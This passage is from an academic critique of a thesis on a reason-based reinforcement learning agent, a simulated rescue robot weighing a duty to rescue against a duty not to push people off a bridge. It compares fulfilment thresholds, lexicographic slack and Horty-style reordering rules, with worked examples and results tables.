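Dargasz also ran the reason-based agent in versions of the bridge where a collision knocks the person off with probability 0.5 and someone in the water may drown at any step. Each test had 1,000 runs, all starting in the dilemma, and she did not retrain the agent.

| Chance of drowning per step | Rescues | Pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 761 | 456 |
| 0.11 | 719 | 458 |
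| 0.30 | 413 | 450 |

The text gives the drowning chance in the second test as 0.1, but the next sentence shows that it was 0.11. According to the text, chance was the only new element, but the appendix lists a map of nine by nine fields with three bridges. It would therefore be unwise to compare these totals closely with those from the smaller map.

The agent's priorities stayed the same. It went to the rescue in every run, and it pushed about as many people when it saved 413 as when it saved 761. Dargasz calls this moral robustness, meaning that an agent's behaviour should change in a morally significant way only when the circumstances do. A rise in the drowning chance from 0.10 to 0.11 hardly seems significant. She concedes that the results at 0.30 are harder to accept, since most rescues failed and the agent still pushed someone in nearly half of the runs.

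No agent waited, so the tests do not show whether waiting would have been better. Each extra step multiplies the drowning person's chance of survival by 0.9 in the first test and by 0.7 in the third. If one step is enough to clear the bridge, waiting would have meant roughly 76 fewer rescues out of 761 in the first test and 124 fewer out of 413 in the third, while avoiding some 450 pushes in each. The actual loss may be smaller, because the robot also loses time when it pushes someone. In the runs that Dargasz observed, it pulled that person out before going on to the original victim. A fulfilment threshold or a reordering rule would have to determine whether avoiding the pushes justifies the lost rescues.

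These random settings would also have been a good test of the overfitting argument, but the reward-maximising agent never ran in them. The algorithm that calculates the ethical weight assumes that each action in a given state leads to exactly one next state. Dargasz says it could be extended to random environments by estimating how likely each next state is, but this would require much more computation and lose the formal guarantee. She suggests using a different multi-objective method in future research. Her only support for the claim that the fixed ranking holds up better under uncertainty is therefore an argument about the design, not a comparison of the two agents.

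Part of that argument is that a reward-maximising agent could suddenly change its behaviour when the drowning chance rises from 0.10 to 0.11. With the rewards from the main experiment, this should not happen in the bridge dilemma. Pushing would carry an expected penalty of 0.5, since only half of all collisions knock anyone off. Waiting one step would lower the expected return of the rescue by at most 0.19 at a drowning chance of 0.10, by 0.20 at 0.11 and by 0.37 at 0.30, so the agent should wait in all three tests. Its behaviour could reverse between 0.10 and 0.11 only if the penalty for pushing were much smaller and fell within a narrow range. Dargasz's broader worry still stands, because a designer could set the penalty within that range without noticing.

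The reason-based agent also relies on such a threshold. Its ranking ignores expected outcomes, but its test for complying with φ_C depends on one, because its moral shield blocks any move for which the guarding network's estimate of a push exceeds 0.8. On the original map, where every collision is a push, the estimate for walking into someone is close to 1. If Dargasz had retrained the network in the random setting, the estimate would have settled near 0.5, and the shield would have let the robot walk into people even with nobody in the water. She avoided this by keeping the old network.

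### Is return a fair measure?

Dargasz objects to judging the two agents by their returns. Return is a sensible measure of moral performance if the right action is the one with the highest expected return, but people disagree about that assumption, which is why the reason-based agent exists. Baum and colleagues aimed for internally justified actions, and an action can meet that standard and still turn out badly. The reason-based agent failed in 587 of its 1,000 rescue attempts, but by this standard it did nothing wrong.

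The objection is convincing against a single score that adds up deliveries, rescues and pushes, but less so against the separate counts. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends keeping ethical objectives apart as a list of returns, so that the trade-offs between them stay visible. On the original map, the two agents had the same rescue rate and one of them pushed nobody. Preferring that agent's record requires neither an exchange rate between rescues and pushes nor a commitment to consequentialism. A strict deontologist who thinks pushing people off bridges is wrong also has reason to care whether a robot did it 44 times or never.

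Dargasz would rather check whether the agent reasons soundly and acts on its reasoning. She suggests a version of the Ethical Turing Test, in which human observers assess whether a machine's decisions are ethically adequate. Critics of that test complain that it treats the machine as a black box, so she would also show the observers which reasons the agent acted on, which would let them criticise the ranking. Her own experiments compared the agent only with the judge that had trained it, and an agent that has learned its judge's ranking will pass that comparison even if the ranking is bad.

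Even the agent's agreement with its judge was incomplete. The judge's rules required the robot to stay off the bridge while someone was on it, and to rescue whoever had fallen in first. From their rewards, the networks had instead learned to move the robot onto an occupied bridge as long as it did not walk into anyone, and to rescue the nearest person first. The judge objected to this although the agent's reasons and ranking matched its own, and the agent disregarded the criticism. Dargasz describes these disagreements but does not count them, so the results do not show how often the agent's conduct would have satisfied its judge.

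Dargasz does give returns a role as a warning sign. If an agent keeps producing bad results, the judge may want to reconsider what they have taught it. This is hard to reconcile with the overfitting argument, because a judge who studies the test results will learn how long people stay afloat on that map. Dargasz answers that the judge should use the results if the simulation is based on real-world statistics, and otherwise should not see them. That seems right, but the case for the fixed ranking then depends on a poor simulation. A judge with reliable figures on drowning can no longer cite ignorance as a reason to put the rescue first in every conflict. However, the agent could not learn a more discriminating rule from that judge, because it has no label for the time left before someone drowns.

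## Relaxing what counts as fulfilling an obligation

The agent has no label for the time a drowning person has left, but its rescue network already estimates the expected return of each move. Before any obligation has prevailed, the first device Dargasz sketches would use these estimates to decide which moves count as fulfilling φ_R.

### How the threshold removes the conflict

Let Q_R(s, a) be the expected return, counting only the reward for the rescue, of taking action a in state s and following the rescue policy afterwards. Under the strict duty, the only move that fulfils φ_R is the one that the rescue policy selects. With a fulfilment threshold τ, every move with a high enough expected return fulfils it:

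T₁^{φ_R}(s) = {a : Q_R(s, a) > τ}.

Suppose the robot stands directly north of the person on the bridge. If it pushes past, it completes the rescue on its fourth step (not counting the time it would need to pull out the person it pushed in). With the usual discount factor of 0.9, pushing past has a return of about 0.73. If the robot stands idle for one step first, it completes the rescue on its fifth step, for a return of about 0.66.

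If τ is 0.6, both moves count as rescuing. Standing idle also complies with φ_C, so it now satisfies both obligations, and the robot does not add ¬(φ_C ∧ φ_R) to its background information. W is then {B, D}, as it is when the person on the bridge is out of the way. The only proper scenario is {δ_C, δ_R}, so both obligations bind and the robot stands idle.

The order δ_C < δ_R remains in the reason theory but has no effect. If τ is 0.7, standing idle doesn't fulfill the obligation to rescue, so the conflict returns and the robot pushes. If τ is close to 0, standing idle fulfills it as long as the rescue has any prospect of success, so the robot almost never pushes, much like an agent with the opposite ranking. An auditor comparing these three robots' reason theories would find the same two rules in the same order.

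So τ determines how often the ranking is used. Dargasz calls such a number an ethical hyperparameter because a designer sets it like any other technical parameter, but it changes how the agent behaves morally. An explanation based only on the agent's reasons would leave out τ.

The effect of τ also depends on the discount factor, which engineers usually choose to make training work well. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.6, a rescue fulfills the duty only if it happens by the fifth step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same threshold, a rescue as late as the 51st step still counts, if the victim can hold out that long. Anyone who changes the discount factor therefore also changes the duty to rescue, unless they adjust τ to match.

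A sharp threshold also brings back a problem that Dargasz finds in reward-maximising agents, whose behaviour can reverse after a tiny change in risk. In the random version of the bridge, suppose a rescue on the fourth step exposes the victim to three chances of drowning. If the chance of drowning is 0.10 per step, pushing past has an expected return of (0.9 × 0.9)³, about 0.53, and waiting one step has 0.43. At 0.11, the returns are 0.51 and 0.41. A robot with a τ of 0.42 would therefore wait in the first case and push in the second. People can at least see the threshold and discuss it, whereas a reward-maximising agent's turning point is hidden in the balance of its rewards.

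The threshold also requires the rescue network's estimates to be accurate, whereas under the strict duty the network only has to rate the best move highest. A network trained in a calm river would still estimate a return of 0.66 for standing idle in a river where people drown within three steps, so the robot would wait there too. This is a realistic concern, because the rescue network in Dargasz's experiments adapted poorly when she moved the dangerous spot.

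### Satisficing

Dargasz links the threshold to satisficing, which means choosing an option that meets a standard instead of looking for the best one. Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s and called the standard an aspiration level. For example, someone selling a house may accept the first offer above a certain price, because they cannot know what later buyers would offer.

The house seller settles for less because finding the best offer would take too long, whereas the bridge robot already knows the fastest rescue and settles for a slower one to avoid pushing someone. Dargasz describes the slower rescue as permissible as long as it avoids violating a moral constraint, but the inequality Q_R(s, a) > τ does not include this condition. Taken literally, the inequality also loosens the duty to rescue when the bridge is empty and the robot has no reason to delay, so a robot four steps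 from completing a rescue could stand idle.

This leniency would be harmless where nobody can drown, as on one of Dargasz's maps, but elsewhere people could die because of it. A designer could prevent this by leaving the rescue network in control and having it choose the move with the highest return for the rescue from those that satisfy both duties. On an empty bridge, the network would again choose the fastest rescue.

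Simon also thought that people lower their aspirations when nothing meets them, but a fixed τ does not adjust. If the fastest rescue takes seven steps, its return is 0.53, so with a τ of 0.6 none of the robot's moves would count as rescuing. The robot would then have a duty it could not fulfil by its own standard, even though the victim might be able to hold out much longer than seven steps. It needs a fallback, such as treating the best available move as sufficient.

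### Thresholds and slack in ranked objectives

Dargasz suggests training such an agent by lexicographic multi-objective reinforcement learning. The agent then pursues its second objective only among the options that are equally good for the first. Exact ties are rare when returns are decimal numbers, so the second objective would hardly ever matter. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to treat nearly equal or sufficiently high returns as ties.

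Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate one method with a donkey between two plates of food. Unlike Buridan's ass, this donkey has a reason to stay in the middle, because if it goes to one plate, someone may steal the other. Gabor and colleagues propose that it should lose as few plates as possible while eating enough to survive. They cap the value of food at the amount needed for survival, so all policies that keep the donkey alive tie on the first objective and are then ranked by how few plates are stolen.

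Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the cut-off value of an action for objective i as

Q̂_i(s, a) = min(τ_i, Q_i(s, a)).

The agent keeps the actions with the highest Q̂₁, then selects from them the actions with the highest Q̂₂, and so on. If rescuing is the first objective and not pushing is the second, all moves that reach τ tie on the rescue, and the robot picks the one least likely to push anybody. If no move reaches τ, the cut-off changes nothing and the robot picks the move that scores highest on the rescue, a fallback that a bare threshold lacks.

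To learn these values, Gabor and colleagues apply the cut-off at every step of the calculation. They warn that this gives only a lower bound on the true value and can lose optimal solutions. Suppose a move is equally likely to lead to a state with a return of 0.9 or one with a return of 0.2. Ignoring one step of discounting, its expected return is 0.55, which meets a threshold of 0.5. But if the algorithm first cuts 0.9 to 0.5, the average is 0.35, which is below the threshold. Li and Czarnecki avoid this by learning the full values and using them only when the agent selects an action.

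Li and Czarnecki also replaced the threshold with slack, an allowed distance from the best available value. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference using a journey. A threshold would require arriving within 30 minutes, while slack would allow taking 20% longer than the fastest possible trip. Dargasz's τ is a threshold in this sense.

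Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, give a formula for slack. The agent starts with the set A₁(s) of all actions and narrows it down one objective at a time:

A_{i+1}(s) = {a ∈ A_i(s) : max_{a′ ∈ A_i(s)} Q_i(s, a′) − Q_i(s, a) ≤ η_i}.

The number η_i is the slack for objective i. To see its effect, suppose the robot on the bridge can choose among three plans. It can push past at full speed, edge past slowly with a 30% risk of knocking the person off, or wait two steps for the bridge to clear. The rescue is the first objective, and a low chance of a push is the second. (The figures are invented, and each plan counts as a single choice.)

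| Plan | Return for the rescue | Loss compared with the best | Chance of a push | Slack at which the robot chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push past | 0.73 | 0 | 1 | below 0.07 |
| Edge past | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.3 | from 0.07 to just under 0.14 |
| Wait two steps | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 or more |

The ranking is the same in every row, and only the slack changes the robot's choice. The choice also depends on plans the robot rejects. With a slack of 0.10, the robot edges past, because waiting is too far below the best rescue. If its motor were too weak to push past at full speed, edging past would be the best rescue, and waiting would be only 0.07 worse. The robot would then wait, although neither plan has changed. This cannot happen with a fixed threshold. At a τ of 0.6, edging past counts as rescuing and waiting does not, whether or not the robot can push.

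Slack does worse in nearly hopeless cases. If the best rescue has an expected return of 0.05 and giving up has a return of 0, a robot with a slack of 0.10 could abandon the victim and still count as fulfilling its duty. A threshold with the fallback would make it attempt the rescue. So would a slack defined as a percentage of the best return, because 0 is not within 20% of 0.05.

### Orders that change between states

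Wray and colleagues also let the designer divide the states into groups and assign each group its own order of objectives. Their example is a car that can drive itself on some roads but not on others. If the driver is tired, the car prioritizes roads where it can drive itself, with no slack. If the driver is alert, it prioritizes travel time, perhaps with some slack so that it can use more of those roads.

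A designer could treat the bridge in the same way, for instance by ranking the rescue above not pushing if the victim's head has gone under, and below it otherwise. The priority would then depend on the situation, but the designer would have to draw up the groups beforehand. With a reordering rule, the agent would instead infer the change of priority from its reasons.

The proof that the planning algorithm for these orders converges relies on the restrictive assumption that the group of states with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed. Wray and colleagues think this can hold, for example, when one group contains the goal and the values in the others depend on it. They also prove that the resulting policy is a Nash equilibrium between the groups, which means that changing the actions in only one group would not improve that group's outcome. An equilibrium can still be poor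 overall. If the actions in one group of states send the robot onto the bridge and those in another send it back, changing the actions in either group alone may not help.

A single weighted reward can't always reproduce a ranking with slack. Wray and colleagues prove this with a small decision problem in which different states would require incompatible weights. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) cites the lexicographic order as a standard example of a preference that no utility function represents. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which an agent's preferences require a reward with two ranked components. These results support keeping the rescue and the pushes separate, but they don't help a designer decide how much slack to allow.

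### How small allowances add up

The fulfilment threshold has a more serious flaw when the robot applies it afresh at every step. Suppose that τ is 0.6 and the person on the bridge has stopped to look at the river. Standing idle counts as rescuing, because its expected return is 0.66. That return is calculated on the assumption that the robot will follow the rescue policy on the next step, and therefore push past the person. But on the next step the robot faces the same situation and gets the same result, so it waits again. It cannot see how long the victim has been in the water, so the result never changes and the robot keeps waiting until the victim drowns.

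Slack allows the same thing, and Wray and colleagues calculate how large the total loss can be. An agent that gives up at most η at each step loses at most

η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ).

To keep the total loss below a chosen limit, the designer has to set the slack per step, η, to (1 − γ) times that limit. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the slack can be only a tenth of the acceptable total loss. For the robot on the bridge, waiting one step lowers the return from 0.729 to 0.656, a loss of 0.073. Permitting this wait takes a slack of at least 0.073, which raises the limit on the total loss to 0.73, the entire value of the rescue. The guarantee is then worthless, because it allows the robot to wait forever and never carry out the rescue.

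Tercan and Prabhu make the same complaint in general terms, that a slack small enough for the guarantee is usually too small to express what people want. They report that Luis Pineda and colleagues, who examined the method in 2015, thought it could be useful in practice even if designers ignore the limit and give up the guarantee. A designer might accept losing the guarantee for travel times, since a somewhat slower trip does little harm, but that loss is harder to accept for a rescue, where someone could die.

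Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their algorithms converge to a policy that is optimal under a ranking. Dargasz cites this research as a possible basis for her device. The algorithms use a tolerance to absorb small errors in the estimated values, and the agent keeps every action whose value is within that tolerance of the best. But the proof for the algorithms that learn action values requires the tolerance to be smaller than the difference between any two actions' values. (Exact ties have to be an exception, or no positive tolerance would qualify.) On the bridge, the tolerance would have to be below 0.073, so the robot could never treat waiting as equivalent to pushing past. For larger tolerances, Skalse and colleagues give a limit only for the two highest-ranked objectives. It is the same kind of limit that Wray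 and colleagues give, the tolerance divided by 1 − γ.

Skalse and colleagues apply their method to safety by ranking a safety constraint first and performance second, whereas the bridge agent ranks its task, the rescue, above its constraint against pushing. Their algorithms can handle either order, but their safety experiments do not show how well a robot would respect a constraint that comes second.

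### Failures in practice

Tercan and Prabhu show that learning with thresholds can fail even in a small maze. The agent's first objective is to reach a goal, and it is rewarded for this only on arrival. Its second is to avoid bad squares on the way. If the threshold is set at the full reward and future rewards are discounted, only the last move before the goal can meet the threshold. Everywhere else, the agent looks only for the fastest way to the goal and ignores the bad squares. Without discounting, every move that leaves the goal reachable has the full value, so the agent can avoid the bad squares forever without reaching the goal.

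The bridge has the same structure. The robot receives the reward for the rescue only at the end, and the wish not to push anyone gives it no reason to hurry. A lower threshold would let the robot avoid pushing at some distance from the victim. But the value of a rescue falls with distance, so the same threshold would be too strict far away and too lenient nearby. Tercan and Prabhu found that thresholds and slack that are the same in every state cannot guarantee that the agent reaches its goal in such problems.

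They also discuss a failure that Peter Vamplew and colleagues reported earlier, which occurs when the agent receives rewards for the first objective before the task ends. At each step, the algorithm compares only the expected future return with the threshold, ignoring what has already happened. Suppose a designer ranks not pushing people first and sets a threshold that allows one push per trip. After the robot has pushed somebody, it may push again, because the algorithm doesn't count the first push and one more is within the threshold.

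Tercan and Prabhu's alternative evaluates the policy as a whole from the start of the task. It improves the first objective until that objective reaches its threshold, then improves the second, accepting only adjustments that should not reduce the first. In a maze with penalties along the way, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In the maze that resembles a rescue, where the main reward came only at the goal, only 4 of 10 did. That is still better than a method that can't solve the task.

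Any of these methods would also make the reason-based agent less flexible. At present, a designer can reverse the ranking of δ_C and δ_R, and the agent follows the new order at once. A policy trained for one order and one threshold would need retraining after such a change. The designer could keep separate networks and combine their values only when the robot moves, but Tercan and Prabhu warn that values learned for one objective without regard to the others lead to choices that serve some objectives poorly.

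### A tolerance for the whole trip

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, avoid the problem of repeated allowances by limiting the total. Their agent looks for the policy that is best for its task among those that comply with an ethical framework. One of these frameworks takes its name from Ross's prima facie duties. Every neglected duty incurs a penalty, and a policy is permissible if its expected total penalty, J(π), stays within a tolerance K:

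maximise V^π subject to J(π) ≤ K.

Svegliato and colleagues tested this on a simulated self-driving car with two duties. The car neglects smooth operation if it drives slowly when there are few pedestrians, and careful operation if it drives too fast for the number of pedestrians. Neglecting careful operation has the higher penalty. They measured the "price of morality", the value the car loses on its navigation task because it follows the framework. On three trips, the loss was 16%, 17% and 24% with a tolerance of 3, and 8%, 7% and 19% with a tolerance of 9.

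In the bridge case, such a limit would stop the robot from waiting forever. If each step the victim spends in the water adds a small penalty, the total for endless waiting exceeds the tolerance. But the designer would have to choose these penalties, and so decide how much delay is as bad as a push. That is odd for a framework named after Ross, who rejected general rules of this kind. The reason-based agent's strict order involves no such trade-off.

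The car also uses its tolerance to neglect duties so that it can arrive sooner, whereas Dargasz would loosen one duty only so that the robot can fulfil another. An optimising agent tends to use up whatever tolerance it is given. In a small user study, seven experts in planning and robotics had to program a car that would break certain speed rules at most once per trip on average. With the duty framework, every expert's car met this limit but used all of it, breaking the rules exactly once. The experts needed 24 minutes on average with the framework, against 45 when they adjusted the rewards instead, and most of the cars built with adjusted rewards were too slow or broke the rules too often.

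Because the limit applies to an average, the agent may also choose between actions at random. With a tolerance of 9, the simulated car drove fast on the first road only some of the time, with a fixed probability. A delivery robot with a tolerance of half a push per trip could push someone on half its trips. Randomising can also satisfy a fulfilment threshold. If pushing has a return of 0.73, waiting has 0.66 and τ is 0.70, a robot would meet the threshold on average by pushing about 60% of the time.

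Rodriguez-Soto distinguishes two ways of evaluating such cases. One applies the standard to the average result, which suits a commuter who takes the same route every day and cares about the average travel time. The other applies it to each result before averaging, which suits a patient who can choose a treatment only once. A person in the river is more like the patient. For them, equal chances of a return of 0.9 and 0.2 are not the same as a certain return of 0.55, although both plans pass a threshold of 0.5 on average. The operator of a thousand robots is more like the commuter and may care mainly about the average. Dargasz's definition uses the expected return, which matches the operator's perspective.

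### The case for having no threshold

Dargasz insists that setting a threshold must be optional. She argues that if an agent counts as fulfilling its duty whenever the expected results are good enough, its designers risk imposing consequentialist thinking on its moral reasoning.

Her worry is clearest for duties to act in a certain way. If the robot has promised to go straight to the victim, it breaks the promise by stopping on the way, even if the rescue is almost certain to succeed. A threshold on expected return would still count the promise as kept.

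But even without the threshold, the duty to rescue depends on expected outcomes, since only the move with the highest estimated return fulfils it. Removing the threshold brings the duty closer to classical consequentialism, because it then demands the best outcome rather than a sufficient one. Non-consequentialists can also accept some leniency. Kant, for example, thought that the duty to help others leaves people some latitude in how and how much they help. The threshold is consequentialist because it measures fulfilment by expected return.

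A judge could loosen the duty without using that measure, for example by requiring the robot to take the shortest route that does not run into anyone. The robot would then fulfil the duty by waiting for the bridge to clear, however long that took, so urgent cases would need a separate provision.

Dargasz considers a related change for another reason. She suggests that the agent could learn from human feedback which behaviour counts as fulfilling an obligation, because hand-written rewards can go wrong. If the robot were rewarded for each rescue, for instance, it might push people in to pull them out. A threshold would not prevent this, since the extra rescues would raise the expected return.

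There is also a technical reason for the option without a threshold that she demands, because no single value of τ reproduces the strict duty. In the example above, a τ of 0.7 rules out waiting when the fastest rescue has a return of 0.73, but it rules out every move when the fastest rescue has a return of 0.53. To preserve the strict duty, a designer therefore needs a separate setting or one of the formulas from the lexicographic methods. Slack of zero reproduces the strict duty everywhere, as does a cut-off value that no rescue can reach. The convergence proofs of Skalse and colleagues cover this strict case, so the guarantees for existing algorithms are firmest when the designer allows no relaxation.

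## Letting expected outcomes reorder the reasons

Unlike the fulfilment threshold, the reordering rule leaves the duty to rescue strict and changes which reason ranks higher. Dargasz prefers it in one respect, because the decisive number appears inside one of the agent's rules. She did not derive the proper scenarios, so those below are deduced from the published definitions.

### Rules that rank other rules

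People often have reasons for giving one reason more weight than another. If the weather forecast favours leaving early and a friend's advice favours staying, the friend's poor record is a reason to put the forecast first. Horty's 2007 article *Reasons as Defaults* treats such priorities as conclusions of default reasoning. It applies this theory to Dancy's argument that the context-dependence of reasons leads to an extreme particularism. A reordering rule illustrates how reasons can depend on context without leading to that particularism, because the rule that changes a reason's importance from one context to another is itself general.

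A variable priority default theory ⟨W, 𝒟⟩ consists of background information W and default rules 𝒟, with no separate ranking. Each rule has a name in the agent's language, here d_C for δ_C and d_R for δ_R. The statement d_C ≺ d_R means that δ_R has priority over δ_C. Such a statement can be a fact in W or the conclusion of a default rule. W also contains the axioms of a strict order, so d_C ≺ d_R and d_R ≺ d_C contradict each other.

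The agent derives a ranking from each scenario S that it considers:

δ <_S δ′ exactly when W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ d ≺ d′.

S is a proper scenario of the variable theory if it is a proper scenario of the fixed priority theory ⟨W, 𝒟, <_S⟩. That is, a set of rules has to pass the earlier test under the ranking that the set itself produces. The agent can check this mechanically, even though it sounds circular. For each candidate set, the agent derives the ranking, works out which rules bind under that ranking, and compares the result with the candidate.

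Horty's *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons* illustrates the procedure with the example of Richard Nixon. Nixon was a Quaker, which is a reason to think he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which is a reason to think he was not. Horty adds a rule that ranks the Quaker reason higher and another that does the reverse. A final rule gives the first of these rules priority over the second, so the Quaker reason prevails. The theory has one proper scenario, in which Nixon is a pacifist.

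Horty also warns that a set of rules can equal its own binding set without being proper. For example, the rule "if A, then A" is triggered as soon as the agent adopts it, even though nothing else supports A. The bridge rules avoid this problem because their premises are facts about the present state or about expected returns, and none depends on another rule's conclusion.

In *Variable Priorities and Exclusionary Reasons in Input/Output Logic*, Tucker (2018) compares Horty's logic with two others for reasons of this kind and finds Horty's broader in scope, partly because it covers reasoning about the relative strength of reasons.

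### The premise and a correction

Dargasz's premise, here called p, is true in a state s if the robot has a move that avoids pushing and still keeps the rescue promising enough:

p: some action a that complies with φ_C has Q_R(s, a) > τ.

As before, Q_R(s, a) is the expected return for the rescue.

The two reordering rules in the thesis are p → d₁ ≺ d₂ and ¬p → d₂ ≺ d₁. In the chapter where they appear, rule 1 concerns the bridge and rule 2 concerns the rescue. With that numbering, the formulas rank the rescue above not pushing when there is time to wait, and below it when there is none, so the robot would push people needlessly in calm water and stand by in an emergency.

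The explanation that Dargasz gives below the formulas has the order the right way round. In the introduction to the thesis she numbers the rules differently, with the rescue as rule 1, and under that numbering the formulas are correct. The mistake is therefore probably a slip in the numbering. With names in place of numbers, the rules are:

δ_p: p → d_R ≺ d_C

δ_¬p: ¬p → d_C ≺ d_R

The agent's test for conflicts has to leave these two rules out because it compares the moves that comply with each obligation, and a move cannot comply with a ranking.

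### When waiting is good enough

Suppose the robot stands directly north of the person on the bridge, someone is drowning, and p is true. W then contains B, D, ¬(φ_C ∧ φ_R), p and the order axioms. These facts trigger δ_C, δ_R and δ_p. Only a contradiction could trigger δ_¬p, so the agent can ignore every consistent candidate that contains it. The rest give these results:

| Candidate S | Ranking derived from S | Binding rules | Proper? |
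|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | none | δ_C, δ_R, δ_p | no |
| {δ_C} | none | δ_C, δ_p | no |
| {δ_R} | none | δ_R, δ_p | no |
| {δ_p} | δ_R < δ_C | δ_C, δ_p | no |
| {δ_C, δ_p} | δ_R < δ_C | δ_C, δ_p | yes |
| {δ_R, δ_p} | δ_R < δ_C | δ_p | no |
| δ_C and δ_R, with or without δ_p | contradictory | none | no |

The robot cannot keep δ_R by leaving out δ_p. If it adopts δ_R alone, δ_p is still triggered and unopposed, so {δ_R} differs from its binding set. Once δ_p is included, δ_C outranks and defeats δ_R. The only proper scenario is {δ_C, δ_p}, so the robot must not push.

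If W contains ¬p instead, the same steps with the roles exchanged give {δ_R, δ_¬p}, so the robot must take the fastest route to the rescue, even though this means pushing past.

These rules can accommodate the judge who decides each case on its details, at least if those details affect the expected return. The judge's two criticisms are consistent because p is false when someone is about to go underwater and true when there are minutes to spare. But the judge cannot teach this through the feedback procedure of Baum and colleagues, because their judge returns an obligation and a present fact that supports it, and a priority statement is not an obligation.

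Even a flat contradiction between learned rules would do less damage than under a fixed ranking. Suppose the agent has learned two unconditional rules, one putting the rescue first and the other putting not pushing first. Because the rules conflict, the agent finds two proper scenarios, one for each ranking. It picks one at random, whereas under a fixed ranking it would drop both duties.

### When the agent has neither p nor not-p

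If W contains neither p nor ¬p, neither reordering rule is triggered. The logical truth "p or not p" does not entail either half. Without a ranking, {δ_C} and {δ_R} are both proper, and the robot chooses between them at random at every step. This favours pushing, as it does in any unranked conflict.

This may happen more often than it seems, even though an agent that computes a return for every move can always compare it with τ. In Dargasz's architecture, the agent builds W from labels for the facts that hold. When nobody is on the bridge, the label B is missing, and the agent does not add ¬B. If a designer adds p as another such label, W will contain p when waiting is good enough and neither p nor ¬p when it is not. δ_¬p would then never apply, and the robot would choose at random in the emergencies the rule is meant for.

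The simplest remedy is to supply ¬p as a label of its own. Horty's treatment of Nixon suggests another, which also covers cases where the rescue network is too unreliable for a verdict either way. Let ⊤ stand for a premise that is always true, and replace δ_¬p with two rules:

δ_gen: ⊤ → d_C ≺ d_R

δ_exc: ⊤ → d_gen ≺ d_p

The general rule δ_gen puts the rescue first. The rule δ_exc lets δ_p override δ_gen when p is known to be true. The only proper scenario is {δ_C, δ_p, δ_exc} if W contains p, and {δ_R, δ_gen, δ_exc} otherwise, whether p is false or unknown.

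A designer could also rank not pushing first by default and make ¬p the exception. The robot would then push only if it had positive evidence that waiting is not good enough. The choice between these versions is moral because it determines who bears the risk when the robot does not know how long the drowning person can hold out.

### Where the two devices agree

Dargasz's tests in random settings allow a rough comparison with the fulfilment threshold. Suppose there is no discounting, so the return for a rescue equals its probability, and waiting one step always clears the bridge. Let τ be 0.35 for both devices. In the first two rows of the table, the return for rushing is the rescue rate measured in those tests, and waiting one step multiplies that return by 0.9 or 0.7.

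| Situation | Return for rushing | Return for waiting | Reordering rule | Fulfilment threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drowning chance 0.10 | 0.761 | 0.685 | waits | waits |
| Drowning chance 0.30 | 0.413 | 0.289 | rushes | rushes |
| Nearly hopeless (invented) | 0.02 | 0.002 | rushes | no move fulfils φ_R |

At a drowning chance of 0.10, waiting scores above τ. Under the reordering rule, this makes p true, so δ_C defeats δ_R and the robot does not push. Under the fulfilment threshold, waiting counts as rescuing, so the duties do not conflict and both bind. At 0.30, waiting scores below τ, and the reordering rule puts the rescue first. Under the fulfilment threshold, only rushing now counts as rescuing, so the duties conflict and the fixed order δ_C < δ_R also puts the rescue first.

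The agreement does not depend on these figures. Let the return from rushing be r and the best return without pushing be w. If w is above τ, both devices permit the robot to wait. If w is at or below τ and r is above it, both make the robot rush. The devices can differ about pushing only when even the fastest rescue fails to reach τ.

Both devices also reverse the robot's conduct at a single point. The two measured rescue rates are close to (1 − q)^2.5, where q is the drowning chance per step, so the return for waiting is about (1 − q)^3.5. This falls below 0.35, the round number at which the robot's conduct switches, when q is roughly 0.26. A robot with either device would therefore wait at a drowning chance of 0.25 and push at 0.27, although waiting lowers the probability of rescue by about 0.12 in both cases.

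The comparison also assumes that the guarding network classifies a step into the person as unsafe. The premise p covers only moves that comply with φ_C, so it depends on that network's safety limit as well as on τ. If Dargasz had retrained the network in the random setting, it would have classified a push as safe. The push would then have complied with both obligations, and the robot would have pushed without detecting any conflict that could lead the rules to reorder the reasons.

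### The nearly hopeless rescue

In the table's last case, the drowning person has a 2% chance of survival if the robot rushes and a 0.2% chance if it waits. The second figure is below τ, so p is false and the reordering rule puts the rescue first. The robot therefore pushes past someone even though this raises the chance of survival by only 1.8 percentage points.

Over a thousand such cases, the robot would save 20 drowning people instead of 2. If half of all collisions knock someone off, it would also knock about 500 people into the river. The invented figures imply that only one person in ten survives each step in this water. If the river is equally dangerous for everyone, and those who fall in must survive one step before the robot pulls them out, about 450 of them would drown.

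The absolute threshold causes this problem, because the premise p is false both when waiting would sacrifice a good chance of rescue and when there was hardly any chance to begin with. The rule doesn't distinguish these cases, so it treats the second as an emergency in which every step matters.

No move reaches the fulfilment threshold of 0.35, so the set of moves that count as rescuing, T₁^{φ_R}(s), is empty. What the agent should then do depends on how it tests for conflicts, which the thesis and the earlier paper define differently.

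In the thesis, two obligations conflict if no action complies with both. An obligation that no action complies with therefore conflicts with every other obligation, so the agent adds ¬(φ_C ∧ φ_R) to W. The fixed order δ_C < δ_R then makes {δ_R} the only proper scenario. The rescue policy takes control and the robot pushes, as it would under the reordering rule, even though the push does not fulfil the duty to rescue by the robot's own standard.

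Baum and colleagues test every group of triggered rules for conflict, and their definition allows groups of one. No action complies with φ_R, so δ_R conflicts by itself, and the agent adds both ¬φ_R and ¬(φ_C ∧ φ_R) to W. δ_R is then conflicted in every scenario and cannot be binding. But it is still triggered, ranks above δ_C and rules out φ_C, so it defeats δ_C, and the only proper scenario is the empty one.

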